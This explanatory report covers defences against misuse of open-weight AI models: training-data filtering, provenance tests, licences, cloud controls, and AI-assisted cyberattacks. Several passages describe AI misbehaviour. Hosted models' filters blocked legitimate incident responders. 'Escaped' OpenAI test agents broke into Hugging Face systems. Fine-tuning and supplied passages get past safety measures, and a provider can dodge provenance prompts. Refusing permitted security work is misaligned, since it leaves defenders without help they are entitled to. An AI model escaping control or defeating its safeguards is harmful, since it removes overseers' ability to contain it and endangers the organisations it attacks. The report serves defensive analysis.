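They measured the effect with a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on this set, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second test in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their general knowledge was as good as the unfiltered model's.

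In their main experiment, O'Brien and colleagues tested the filtering's durability by training the finished models further on up to 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still resisted learning the removed material, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training.

They also trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This quickly weakened circuit breaking, the best of the added safeguards, which trains a model to scramble its own processing of a forbidden subject. The filtered models' scores on the biology questions didn't change. This second result matters more for derivatives, because most come from people who aren't trying to remove anything. An accounts vendor that fine-tunes a model on invoices could remove an added safeguard without knowing it, but the model would gain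 the missing knowledge only if someone supplied it.

The durability has been shown only up to 305 million tokens, which is about 1/1,800 of what the models originally learned from and about 1/600 of the European threshold for a new model. Someone with a bigger budget could train for longer. The models were also small. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, more than 400 times as many, and a much larger model might infer some of the missing facts from related subjects.

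Filtering also can't stop a model from using information in its prompt. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models a passage containing the answer, the models answered well, as they would if a search tool retrieved the passage. Circuit breaking prevented this, so the two methods complement each other, but no combination withstood an attack that used both further training and a supplied passage. The researchers reply that a person with a search tool could read the same passage without the model's help. That is true for their questions, which they designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the text, but it is less reassuring when the text itself is hard to understand.

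O'Brien and colleagues also mixed deliberately false biology into the training data to make the model harder to retrain, but this worked no better than filtering alone and often raised the models' scores on the questions. They suspect that even false biology made the models familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

The method suits knowledge that appears in recognisable documents and that few users need. It probably would not work for hacking, because much of what an attacker needs to know is ordinary programming.

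### Testing descent from answers alone

If someone misuses a derivative or finds a flaw in its parent, it helps to know which models descend from which, but whoever offers the derivative may not say. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test for this that requires only sending prompts to the models and reading their outputs.

The test works because a fine-tuned model still answers many prompts much as its parent would, even on subjects that the fine-tuning didn't cover. But all language models give somewhat similar answers, because they learned from similar text. The tester therefore also compares the suspect model with models known to be unrelated, to check whether its answers match the supposed parent's more than chance would explain.

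With invented numbers, a simplified version might go like this. The tester sends 1,000 prompts to a suspect, a possible parent and ten unrelated models. The suspect gives the parent's answer on 620 prompts, and the closest unrelated model's answer on 500. With *p₁* and *p₂* as the two shares, *p̄* as their average and *n* as the number of prompts,

z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(2p̄(1 − p̄)/n) = (0.62 − 0.50) / √(2 × 0.56 × 0.44/1,000) ≈ 5.4

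Here *z* measures the size of the difference relative to random variation. Because the tester makes ten comparisons, each has to meet a stricter standard than usual, or one could easily look significant by luck. Dividing the customary 5% false-alarm risk by ten gives 0.5%, which requires a *z* of about 2.6. With a *z* of 5.4, the suspect is very probably a derivative.

Nikolić and colleagues report a precision of 90–95% and a recall of 80–90% on two collections with more than 600 models in total. So 5–10% of the models that the test identified as derivatives were not derivatives, and the test missed 10–20% of the real ones.

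The test's precision would be lower in a wide search. If half the models in a trial are derivatives, a precision of 92.5% and a recall of 85% mean that the test wrongly flags about 7% of unrelated models. In a search of 1,000 models that included only 20 derivatives, it would find 17 of them and wrongly flag about 68 others. The test is therefore much more useful for checking a model already under suspicion than for searching a hosting site.

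Heavy modification weakens the signal. If more training reduced the suspect's agreement with its parent from 62% to 52%, *z* would fall to 0.9 and the test would find nothing. Sending 20,000 prompts instead of 1,000 would raise *z* to about 4. But once the suspect agrees with its parent no more than with an unrelated model, no number of prompts will help. The trials also used small models, with 30 million to 4 billion parameters.

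A host can change a model's answers without changing its weights, for instance with a new system prompt. *Stemma* (2026) describes a newer test that aims to recognise a model despite such changes. The test needs only text replies from the suspect model, but it needs the scores that the parent model gives each possible next token. This suits a developer looking for copies of its own model, since it has access to those scores. The suspect's provider may know how the test works in general, but the prompts must stay secret because a provider that recognised them could answer them differently.

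### Licences, hosting sites and cloud providers

Provenance tests are meant partly for enforcing licences, but some licences contain few conditions to enforce. RedMonk (2026) distinguishes models under an approved open-source licence, such as Apache or MIT, from those whose weights are merely available. GLM-5.2 has an MIT licence, as Forkast reported, which allows almost any use by anyone who keeps the copyright notice. Z.ai would have no claim under that licence against someone who used the model for an attack.

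A stricter licence can forbid certain uses, but to enforce it the developer has to learn of a violation, identify who committed it and take them to court. This can work against the accounts vendor, which has customers and a reputation to lose. The threat of being sued for breach of contract is unlikely to deter a criminal who already risks prison for breaking into computers.

Hosting sites such as Hugging Face can take down a model's page, which makes the model harder to find but doesn't affect existing copies. Because the site holds the uploaded files, it can look for copies of a banned model by comparing weights directly, without relying on the models' answers to prompts. It can't do anything about copies that people share elsewhere.

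Cloud providers have more influence over the largest models, because few people own the machines to run them. The cyber insurer Resilience makes this argument in *Agentic attacks can now be done at the price of a laptop* and contrasts GLM-5.3 with a much smaller Chinese model, Qwen3.8-27B. At two bytes per parameter, they need

GLM-5.3: 743 billion × 2 bytes ≈ 1.5 terabytes of memory

Qwen3.8-27B: 28 billion × 2 bytes = 56 gigabytes

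The first needs at least eight data-centre processors, and a legitimate company renting them out may have to check who its customers are. The second can run offline on hardware that a person can buy, especially since operators often compress models to a quarter of that size with some loss of quality.

An identity check gives the cloud company a name to hand to the police, but the company may not learn what the customer runs. The check is also only a temporary obstacle, because models small enough for consumer graphics cards catch up with the frontier within a year, according to an August 2025 finding in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Large open models already come out several months after the closed models they match. So once a large open model has a dangerous ability, a rule for cloud providers would probably delay the ability's further spread by well under a year, and only for people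 who don't own a data centre.

### The refused responders at Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face needed an open model to investigate a break-in. OpenAI's escaped test agents had broken into part of Hugging Face's infrastructure and moved through several internal clusters over a weekend. The company's responders wanted language models to help them reconstruct what had happened from a log of more than 17,000 events.

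The responders first tried leading commercially hosted models. The analysis required submitting many real attack commands, and the providers' filters blocked the requests. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The responders switched to running GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model themselves also kept the attacker's data, including the stolen credentials in it, inside the company.

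Hugging Face published this account on 16 July, before it knew which model was behind the attack. It considered a jailbroken hosted model and an unrestricted open one as possibilities.

The responders switched to a less capable model. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. The responders could use it because of the same readiness to comply that worried SaferAI.

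Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". It advised other defenders to choose and check a model they can run themselves before they need it. A provider could solve part of the problem by approving security teams in advance, as Anthropic does for Mythos. But an approved team would still have to send its stolen credentials to another company during a break-in.

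### Cheap open models in attackers' hands

Four months later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI, according to Martin (2026), *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers were using agent software that security testers had built to find weaknesses, and combining it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell access to hosted models. The software works fast, searches exhaustively and costs little to run.

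The agency didn't separate attacks that used open models from those that used resold access, so its report can't show how many would have happened without open weights. The report does suggest that attackers could still use resold access if the weights were closed. The agency also found that the attackers exploited old weaknesses, that their attacks were noisy and so easy to detect, and that ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them.

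That advice includes installing updates promptly, and open models have made this more urgent. In October Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but hadn't yet reached users. Firefox's developers can run the same model to learn which fixes are most urgent, but they still have to get the update onto millions of computers, and attackers can target any that haven't received it.

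David Chismon, one of the agency's technology chiefs, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on. Hugging Face's responders were using GLM-5.2 to read a log after the break-in, with people there to check the result, which is easier to trust than an autonomous defence.
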